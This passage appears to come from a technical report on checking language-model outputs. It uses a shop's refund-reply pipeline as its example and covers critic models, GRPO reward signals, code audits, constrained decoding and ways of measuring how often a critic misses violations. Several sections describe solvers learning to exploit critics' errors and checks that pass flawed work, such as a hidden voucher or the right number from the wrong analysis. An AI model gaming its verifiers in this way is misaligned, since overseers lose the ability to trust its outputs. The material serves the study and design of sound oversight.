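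The pairs explain the difference. A rule can select well just by ranking a good design first, but training also depends on what is wrong with the designs ranked last. Under the tuned sum, the chosen designs were feasible only 13 percentage points more often than the rejected ones, compared with 48 points under the filter, so the solver learned little about feasibility from the pairs. Raising the multiple to 0.1 made the pairs more informative, and the success rate rose to 77.0%. In the refund pipeline, if the main fault of the lowest-ranked replies is curtness, the solver will learn to be courteous but not to stay within the cap.

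The gap may depend on the task. With the heart-recording programs, solvers trained using the best selection rule and those trained using the filter differed by at most 0.7 points, because the two rules produced mostly the same pairs. Cieślak and Łubiński's method for choosing a better training rule also failed its preregistered test on this task.

### Errors shared within a training group

Many training methods compare several outputs for the same task. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the solver writes a group of outputs, often eight, and a verifier gives each a reward *r*, here 1 or 0. The method then calculates each output's advantage,

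*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If the critic's errors are independent, they add noise and slow training. Training still moves in the right direction as long as the critic accepts compliant replies more often than violating ones, because compliant replies then receive higher rewards on average. But if the errors coincide, so that all eight replies get the cap wrong in the same way and the critic accepts them all, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't train the solver to correct the mistake.

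The signal can also favour violations. Suppose the critic accepts six replies that contain the voucher trick and rejects the two compliant replies as ungenerous. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each violating reply gets an advantage of +0.58 and each compliant one gets −1.73, so training pushes the solver towards the violation. Generating more replies to the same complaint won't correct this if they share the same fault.

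Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how strongly errors coincide in 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. The correlation between verifier errors in the same group was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.56). With correlation *ρ* and *n* answers, the group carries as much information about verifier error as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

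independent answers. For eight answers this is 8 / 4.71, or about 1.7. The correlation was high for answers with fractions, square roots or intervals, which have many equivalent forms, and close to zero for those with units or percent signs.

This figure needs caution because the verifiers were programs that compared an answer with a reference, not language models, and Xin did not train a solver to measure the correlation's effect. Some problems are harder to mark than others, which would make errors cluster within groups even if they were independent for any given problem. Xin also calculated the correlation without the human labels used in another part of the study, and doesn't explain how verifier errors were distinguished from correct rejections. Some of the 0.53 may therefore reflect wrong answers that cluster on hard problems. The argument about training signals doesn't depend on the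 exact figure, but the size of the problem for language-model critics is unknown.

### Training critics against independent evidence

Several methods try to keep a critic reliable during training by rewarding it for agreeing with something outside both the solver and the critic. These are *RLAC*, CTRL (Xie and colleagues), ExecuCritic (Cao and He, 2026) and Critique-RL (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

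| Method | What earns the critic a reward | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| RLAC | naming a fault that the output really has | a fact checker that uses Wikipedia, or the result of running a test case |
| ExecuCritic | predicting whether a program works and how it fails | hidden unit tests |
| CTRL | feedback that leads to a working program | unit tests |
| Critique-RL | a correct verdict, and later also a correct revision | known answers to mathematics problems |

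In *RLAC*, the critic names the most likely fault and an outside validator checks only that fault. If the validator confirms it, the critic earns the reward, and otherwise the solver does. With this method, 88.9% of the facts in eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B were correct after 76,800 checks, while a method that checked every fact reached 86.7% after about 439,000. The method depends on the validator. When random labels replaced the validator's results in a run with a smaller model, the share of correct facts ended slightly below where it had started.

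ExecuCritic adds the critic's opinion to the training signal only as far as the tests support it. Cao and He replace the advantage *A* with

*A* + 0.5 × *ρ* × *S*,

where *S* is the critic's score, standardised within the group, and *ρ* is now the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results in that group. If the critic ranks working programs above broken ones, *ρ* is high and its scores count. If its ranking is unrelated to the results, *ρ* is near zero and they hardly count. With Qwen3-8B, the average score on six programming benchmarks was 48.3%, compared with 46.0% when the critic's scores always counted in full and 44.9% for training on test results without a critic. The safeguard has a limit: if all eight programs fail, there is no ranking to compare with the critic's, so the tests can't show whether to trust it.

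In CTRL, Xie and colleagues train only the critic. It first learns to imitate critiques written with access to the test results, then is rewarded whenever the solver's revision passes the tests. On a set of difficult programming problems, the solver solved 7.9% alone, 11.8% after one critique from the trained critic and 16.2% after up to five. With an untrained critic, it solved only 9.2% after five rounds. The macro-F1 of the critic's verdicts rose from 0.61 to 0.69 in the imitation stage, but barely rose further when the reward was added.

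Xi and colleagues found the same weakness on mathematics problems. When they rewarded the critic only for the results of revisions made after its critique, it became too cautious or too aggressive, depending on the reward. It got better at judging right answers but worse at judging wrong ones, or the reverse. Critique-RL therefore rewards only correct verdicts at first, then also rewards correct revisions.

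With Qwen2.5-3B on competition mathematics, Critique-RL's verdicts were 82.8% accurate, and those of a critic trained with CTRL's method were 69.3% accurate. The solver's initial score was 36.9%, so rejecting every answer would have been 63.1% accurate. The CTRL critic still raised that score to 46.1%, and Critique-RL raised it to 48.6%. A critic can evidently help a solver a good deal while judging its answers poorly. Improvement after revision is therefore the wrong measure for an operator who relies on verdicts to stop a 65-dollar refund.

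None of these sources of ground truth exists for the rule against admitting liability, so a lawyer would have to decide whether a reply breaks it. *RLAC*'s approach would require the least work from the lawyer, who would only have to judge the sentence the critic had singled out, but even its smallest biography run needed 38,400 checks. CTRL would need a lawyer to judge every revised reply, and ExecuCritic would need one to judge every reply in every training group.

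The shop could more realistically have lawyers label a fixed set of the solver's current replies and train the critic on those verdicts alone. Critique-RL trains its critic on verdicts alone in its first stage, and IF-CRITIC does so with labels from models. If the shop then trained the solver against this critic, the replies would change, and the lawyers would have to label new ones to check whether the critic still worked. Replacing the lawyers with another language model would be cheaper, but the solver and critic could both learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

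## Comparing critics with code checks and combined designs

Code can check four of the refund pipeline's five constraints, and Zhao and colleagues found that code checks length limits more accurately than a model does. It is harder to say how much a whole pipeline improves when code does some of the critic's checks, and which violations the pipeline still misses.

### Replacing the critic with code

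Gundawar and colleagues tested this in 2024 with LLM-Modulo, a design in which a language model proposes plans and a set of programs checks them. A format check runs first, and only drafts it can read go on to the other checks. For trips between several cities, one program checked the length of each stay, another checked that the flights existed, and a third checked that the traveller was in the right city for each event. A controller then combined the reported errors into one prompt with the task and the last draft, and the model tried again for up to ten rounds.

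| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips between cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

Current models would start from much higher scores, but the design still has the same limits. Gundawar and colleagues took their critics from the benchmarks' own scoring code, so a plan that the critics approved was almost certain to be scored as correct. The table therefore mainly shows how often the solver found an acceptable plan within ten rounds. A shop has no such scoring code for its refund replies, so it has to write its own checks, which may leave something out.

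The meeting task may have this kind of omission. The goal was to meet as many friends as possible, but the only check after the format check was for clashes of time and place. As described, that check would accept a plan to meet one friend when five were available.

In a newer experiment, *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compares code checks with self-review on the same drafts. The model, gpt-5.6-luna, configured railway layouts, for example by choosing which track sensors each route depends on. It wrote three first drafts for each of 24 tasks, and 23 of the 72 drafts met every requirement. Each kind of repair was then limited to two rounds. The number of successes rose to 29 when the model reviewed its own work against the rules, and to 51 when programs reported the actual violations and where they were.

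The second kind of repair also discarded any change that broke a requirement the draft already met, so the 22 extra successes can't all be credited to better feedback. The advantage of code was smaller in two other tests. On 144 drafts with planted faults, self-review repaired 129 and feedback from code repaired 140. A stronger model, gpt-5.6-terra, solved 18 of the 24 tasks at the first attempt and 22 with either kind of repair, though this test used only one run per task.

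After repair with feedback from code, 20 layouts still broke the same rule about neighbouring signals. In 16 of these cases, the solver proposed a change that would have broken something else, and the program rejected it. The program kept the layouts from getting worse, but the solver still had to find a change that satisfied all the rules at once.

### Blocking violations during writing

Code can also act before a draft is finished. To write each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one. In constrained decoding, a program compares the text so far with a grammar, a formal description of all valid outputs. The program sets the score of every token that would break the grammar to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. For instance, after the field name "amount" in a JSON object, the grammar allows only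 a colon (and perhaps a space).

*Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in FALCON, a system for problems such as planning delivery routes. FALCON adapts the grammar to each problem, so with 20 stops the model can write only the numbers 0 to 19. This guarantees that any finished output has a valid format.

A valid format doesn't guarantee that the output satisfies the constraints. A correctly written list of stops can still overload the van or visit the same customer twice. Liu and colleagues deal with this in a second step, where a repair program splits overloaded routes, deletes repeated stops and inserts missing ones. They require three things of such a program:

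- Its result always satisfies the constraints.
- It leaves a solution alone if the solution already satisfies them.
- The size of its changes is at most proportional to the size of the violation.

From the third requirement they derive a limit on how much worse a repair can make a solution. Let *x* be the solution, *R*(*x*) the repaired version, *f* the cost and *v*(*x*) the size of the violation. Then

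*f*(*R*(*x*)) ≤ *f*(*x*) + *L* × *α* × *v*(*x*),

where *α* limits how far the repair moves the solution per unit of violation, and *L* limits how much the cost changes per unit of movement.

FALCON's "100% feasibility" follows from the first requirement, so it covers only the constraints written into the repair program. In the refund pipeline, a repair program could lower any amount above 50 dollars to 50. The amount field would then always respect the cap, but the message might still promise the customer 65 dollars.

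Putting the cap into the grammar can produce strange refunds. Suppose the solver writes numbers one digit at a time and is about to offer 65 dollars, which is over the cap. The grammar allows the 6, because 6 dollars is within the cap, but blocks the 5, so the customer gets 6 dollars. Ma and colleagues make the general point that blocking tokens one by one changes how likely the model is to produce each valid output, so a valid output may not be one the model would otherwise have been likely to produce.

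Constrained decoding works well for enforcing format. Ma and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, describe car software components in 20 cases, with three runs per case. All 60 outputs had the required structure when constrained decoding enforced it, compared with 45 when it was only specified in the prompt. The 15 failures came from the same five cases in every run, so the experiment amounts to about 20 independent tests. All 60 prompt-only outputs were readable JSON, but some had lists in the wrong form or references at the wrong level. In a further set of runs that recorded each step, the grammar blocked the model's first choice at fewer than 1% of steps.

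### Auditing and withholding legal decisions

Correct structure made much less difference when Ma and colleagues tested legal decisions. They asked gpt-5.6-luna which country's courts had jurisdiction in 60 invented disputes that crossed European borders. Each answer was a record with fields for the conclusion, the type of jurisdiction, the legal provisions relied on and whether the answer was conditional. Two graduate students in private international law had agreed on reference answers beforehand.

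The researchers compared four conditions. Each one after the first kept most of the previous condition and added something. The model answered every case three times in each condition, for 180 outputs.

| What the condition added | Outputs released | Outputs that met the endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 180 | 73 |
| Relevant legal provisions | 178 | 96 |
| Enforced output format | 180 | 101 |
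| Audit by code, one repair, withholding | 176 | 143 |

The pipeline succeeded only if it released an output that had a valid structure, followed the delivery rules and matched the reference answer on four points. Enforcing the format added only five successes, a difference that could be due to chance. The last condition added 42 successes, or 23.3 percentage points (95% interval 13.3 to 33.9).

The audit program had no access to the reference answers. It checked whether the fields were consistent with each other and whether the cited provisions were among those supplied. In one case, two parties from Italy had agreed that Swedish courts would hear their disputes, but one of them sued in Italy. The model correctly answered that the Italian court should decline the case, but gave the wrong type of jurisdiction. The program reported that the type didn't fit the conclusion, and the model corrected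 the type.

The model had one chance to repair each output that failed the audit. The pipeline withheld the four outputs that failed again and released the other 176. Of those releases, 33 (19%) did not meet the endpoint, compared with 79 of 180 (44%) without the audit.

In the published counts, 17 of the 118 outputs that passed the audit at once (14%) missed the endpoint. The audit sent back another 62, and the pipeline released 58 of them after repair. Of those 58, 16 (28%) missed the endpoint, about twice the rate for outputs that passed at once. Stroebl and colleagues had found this pattern with programs. Repair made 40 mismatched outputs match the reference, but it also made three that had matched it stop matching.

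Since the pipeline withheld only four outputs, nearly all the improvement came from repair. The experiment did not test having the model retry without the audit's feedback, so part of the improvement could have come from the extra attempt.

The endpoint is also an imperfect measure, because it counts the cited provisions as correct if at least one of them is on the required list. Legal experts examined three answers closely and found that one, from the second condition, met the endpoint but was wrong in substance. The mistake was the reasoning that the courts of Amsterdam had jurisdiction because the trader was based in the Netherlands. Nobody has measured how many of the 143 contain similar mistakes.

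### Faults in the checking code

A faulty code check gets every output of the affected kind wrong. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, report several such faults in their own checking code. They had language models write programs to control a steel rolling mill, which presses a hot slab thinner in a series of passes. Each program sets how much to reduce the thickness on each pass, how long to wait and how fast to roll.

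The researchers audited 174 of these programs automatically. The audit ran each program on 207 test inputs and used Z3, a theorem prover that can prove a property for every valid input. The final version of the audit proved three safety properties for all 174 programs, including that they never roll a slab thinner than its target.

An earlier version of the audit had falsely flagged 22 programs as violators, because its test inputs differed from those of the simulated mill. For 11 programs, the lists of permitted waiting times and speeds were one entry too short, so the programs failed when they looked up the last entry. For the other 11, the lists wrongly permitted a wait and a speed of zero. These programs correctly picked the smallest permitted value, and the audit then rejected the zero.

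Another fault made the audit too lenient. One property required a program to make larger reductions when the slab was thicker. When Z3's translator reached a line of code it couldn't translate, it kept the variable's old value. For the best-performing program, Z3 therefore analysed a constant reduction of zero, which satisfies the property trivially. The audit reported the property as proved for 63 programs in the same way.

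The best program breaks the rule. It sets a reduction of 2.0 millimetres when the slab is 7.00 millimetres thick, but only 0.7 when the slab is 7.05. After Siboni and colleagues fixed the fault, Z3 no longer reported proving or refuting this property for any program. The test inputs revealed violations in 13 programs, but not in the best one.

A third check compared a fixed formula with itself instead of with the program's output, so all 174 programs passed. The corrected check proved the property for 98 of them.

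The same mistakes are easy to make in a refund pipeline. A check that records an amount of 0 whenever it can't read the field would approve every reply with an unreadable amount. An operator probably wouldn't notice, because the approval rate would look normal.

A check can also be correct and still leave out something important. For example, a reply that refunds nothing satisfies any refund cap. Similarly, the best control program met all the safety properties but sometimes stopped making progress. In one test, it had to roll a slab down to 2 millimetres, and at 5.400015 millimetres it began requesting reductions of 0.5 millimetres. The mill does not act on reductions below 1 millimetre, so the program repeated the same request until the test ended. The program failed to finish 5 of 42 unfamiliar tasks, but the audit had no rule requiring it to finish.

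### The right number from the wrong analysis

Checks that compare a result with a known correct answer can also pass bad work, even though they seem safer. *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation* (Wu, Wang and Fan, 2026) tested models on 2,000 requests for analyses of electricity networks. A model writes a program for each request, and the program passes if its final number matches the reference.

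The researchers then re-examined 610 outputs that had passed. They reran the programs, recording what each one did, and two power engineers reviewed the suspicious cases. They set aside 38 outputs because the request itself was faulty, for example because it was ambiguous. Of the remaining 572, they ruled 143 (25%) invalid. (The number of successful legal outputs also happens to be 143.) The invalid programs had reached the right number after analysing the wrong network, leaving out a requested change or reading the wrong column of a table.

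The sample included more outputs from weak models than an operator would normally see. When the sample was weighted to represent the open models with the full method that Wu and colleagues recommend, 18.5% of outputs were invalid (95% interval 15.1% to 22.0%). The share ranged from 45% for the smallest models to 15% for the strongest group.

The share also depended on what information the solver received. In 170 pairs of passing outputs, matched by model and request, 34.1% were invalid when the solver had received only error messages, and 12.4% when it had also received documentation chosen for the request. The check was the same in both cases, so an operator can't assume that a false acceptance rate measured with one solver will hold for another.

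Wu and colleagues looked for ways to find the invalid outputs with less effort. Making the numerical match ten times stricter would have removed about 40% of them and less than 2% of the valid ones. Automatic checks of how the programs ran flagged 332 of the 610 outputs, and the reviewers confirmed 129 of those as invalid. The researchers also reviewed the 278 unflagged outputs and found 14 more invalid ones. The checks therefore found 90% of the invalid outputs, but most of their flags were false alarms, so they are more useful for choosing what people should read than for rejecting outputs automatically.

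Numerical matching sometimes erred in the other direction, by rejecting correct analyses. Of 100 outputs that ran but didn't match the reference, eight contained the right analysis but presented the result in a form the check couldn't match.

In the refund pipeline, a 40-dollar refund passes the cap check even if the solver looked at the wrong order. To catch that error, the shop would have to compare the reply with its own record of the order.

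### A design for the refund pipeline

These results suggest using code for every check it can decide completely and leaving only the rest to the critic. For the refund replies, the pipeline could work as follows.

1. The operator keeps the cap, the word range, the approved clauses and the rule on liability in one settings file. Every component reads its values from that file each time it runs.
2. The solver writes under constrained decoding, which enforces the three JSON fields and allows only the 12 approved clauses.
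3. The solver leaves a placeholder in the message where the refund belongs, and a program fills in the value from the amount field. The two figures then can't differ.
4. Code checks that the amount is readable and within the cap, that the finished message has 80 to 120 words and that it contains no other sum of money. If the amount is zero, the cited clause must be one that allows the shop to refuse a refund.
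5. A critic in a new conversation reads the complaint, the reply and the rules that need judgement. It returns a separate verdict for each rule and quotes the sentence behind any objection.
6. The solver receives all the objections together, and every revision goes through all the checks again.
7. If no draft has passed after three rounds, the pipeline withholds the reply and sends the case to a member of staff with the drafts and verdicts.

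Ma and colleagues relied heavily on the idea in the third step. In their main trial on car software, all 60 runs passed every check, but programs had filled in or enforced 1,734 required details before the final check. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence about the model, but the pipeline design is sound, because the model can't get a value wrong if it never writes it.

The critic's main task is to enforce the rule against admitting liability. It also has to judge whether the cited clause covers the complaint and whether the message promises anything of value besides the refund, because code can't settle either question. The second check catches the 15-dollar voucher even if the solver calls it "a little something for your next order". As in MirageCheck, the critic could list what the message promises before it sees the rule.

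The critic should not recheck the cap or the word count. If code has already checked the length correctly, a critic that miscounts can only add false rejections. A pipeline could still log the critic's doubts about such rules, which might help someone find a fault in the code.

If a program crashes or the critic's verdict is unreadable, the pipeline should treat the draft as rejected.

If the code is correct, no released reply breaks the cap, the word range, the format or the list of clauses. The rule on liability has no such guarantee. Suppose the solver admits liability in 5% of drafts, and the critic misses 30% of these violations and wrongly rejects 2% of compliant drafts. By the formula for *q*, the share of violations among accepted replies is 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.931) = 1.6%. The critic cuts the violation rate by about two-thirds, and the operator has to decide whether the remaining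 1.6% is tolerable.

Withholding drafts also leaves work for staff, and how much depends on how often the solver can produce an acceptable draft. In the legal trial the pipeline withheld 2% of outputs, but the coded critics in LLM-Modulo left GPT-4o with no approved plan for 76% of travel requests. A shop with a rate closer to 76% would save its staff very little work.

### Measuring the pipeline

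The operator can begin by editing compliant replies so that each breaks a single rule, for instance by adding a sentence that admits liability, and checking whether the critic rejects them. The test set should also include compliant replies that look suspicious, such as an apology that admits nothing, to measure false rejections. The code should be tested too, with amounts of 50.00 and 50.01, an empty field and an amount written in words. The last two would expose a check that approves any input it can't parse.

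Suppose the critic catches all 300 planted admissions of liability. If its true false acceptance rate were *m*, the chance of no misses in 300 independent tests would be (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

A false acceptance rate above about 1% would therefore produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below that. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a miss.

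| Misses in 300 tests | Upper limit for the false acceptance rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but 300 variations on a few sentences are not independent. Suppose the set consists of 30 different admissions, each reworded ten times, and the critic's errors on versions of the same admission have a correlation of 0.5. Under the formula that Xin applied to groups of answers, each group of ten is equivalent to about 1.8 independent tests, and the whole set to about 55. The upper limit then rises from 1% to roughly 5%.

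The limit also applies only to violations like the planted ones. The solver's own admissions may be much harder to spot, judging by the gap between Canaverde and colleagues' results and Wen and colleagues' results.

The operator therefore needs natural violations as well, and can find them by auditing the critic's decisions. Suppose the critic reviews 10,000 drafts in a month, accepting 9,400 and rejecting 600. People who don't know the verdicts read a random 500 of the accepted drafts and find eight violations, or 1.6%. They also read 200 of the rejected drafts and find that 120, or 60%, broke the rule.

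| | Drafts | Estimated violations | Estimated compliant drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,400 | 150 | 9,250 |
| Rejected | 600 | 360 | 240 |

The critic missed about 150 of 510 violations, a false acceptance rate of 29%, and wrongly rejected about 240 of 9,490 compliant drafts, or 2.5%. This estimate takes 700 readings, compared with about 2,000 if people read drafts at random until they found 100 violations, but it is less precise. Eight violations in 500 accepted drafts are compatible with a true share of about 0.7% to 3.1%, which puts the false acceptance rate between roughly 15% and 45%.

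Auditing only suspicious replies would not give these figures. In the power-system study, the researchers found the 14 invalid outputs that the automatic checks had missed, but only because they also reviewed the unflagged outputs. Two people should read at least some of the same drafts to check that the rule is clear.

The parameter-swap test shows whether the pipeline uses the current settings. Code can fail it too, if a programmer typed the number 50 into the check instead of making the check read it from the file. The rule on liability contains no number, but the operator can change its content, for example by letting the shop admit faults that the manufacturer has already confirmed. The verdicts should then change for replies about those faults and stay the same for all others.

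None of these tests shows how much of an improvement comes from the critic's judgement rather than from the extra drafts. To find out, the operator can run some requests with a critic that rejects drafts at random, as often as the real one does. Both critics should give the same general request to revise, so that they differ only in which drafts they reject. If the drafts that the random critic releases contain just as few violations, the real critic's verdicts are not enforcing the rule.

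The results hold only for the solver, critic and rules that the operator tested. If any of them changes, the operator can easily rerun the set of planted violations, and can add each natural violation it finds to that set. But it has to start the audit of accepted replies again, because a new solver will make different mistakes.
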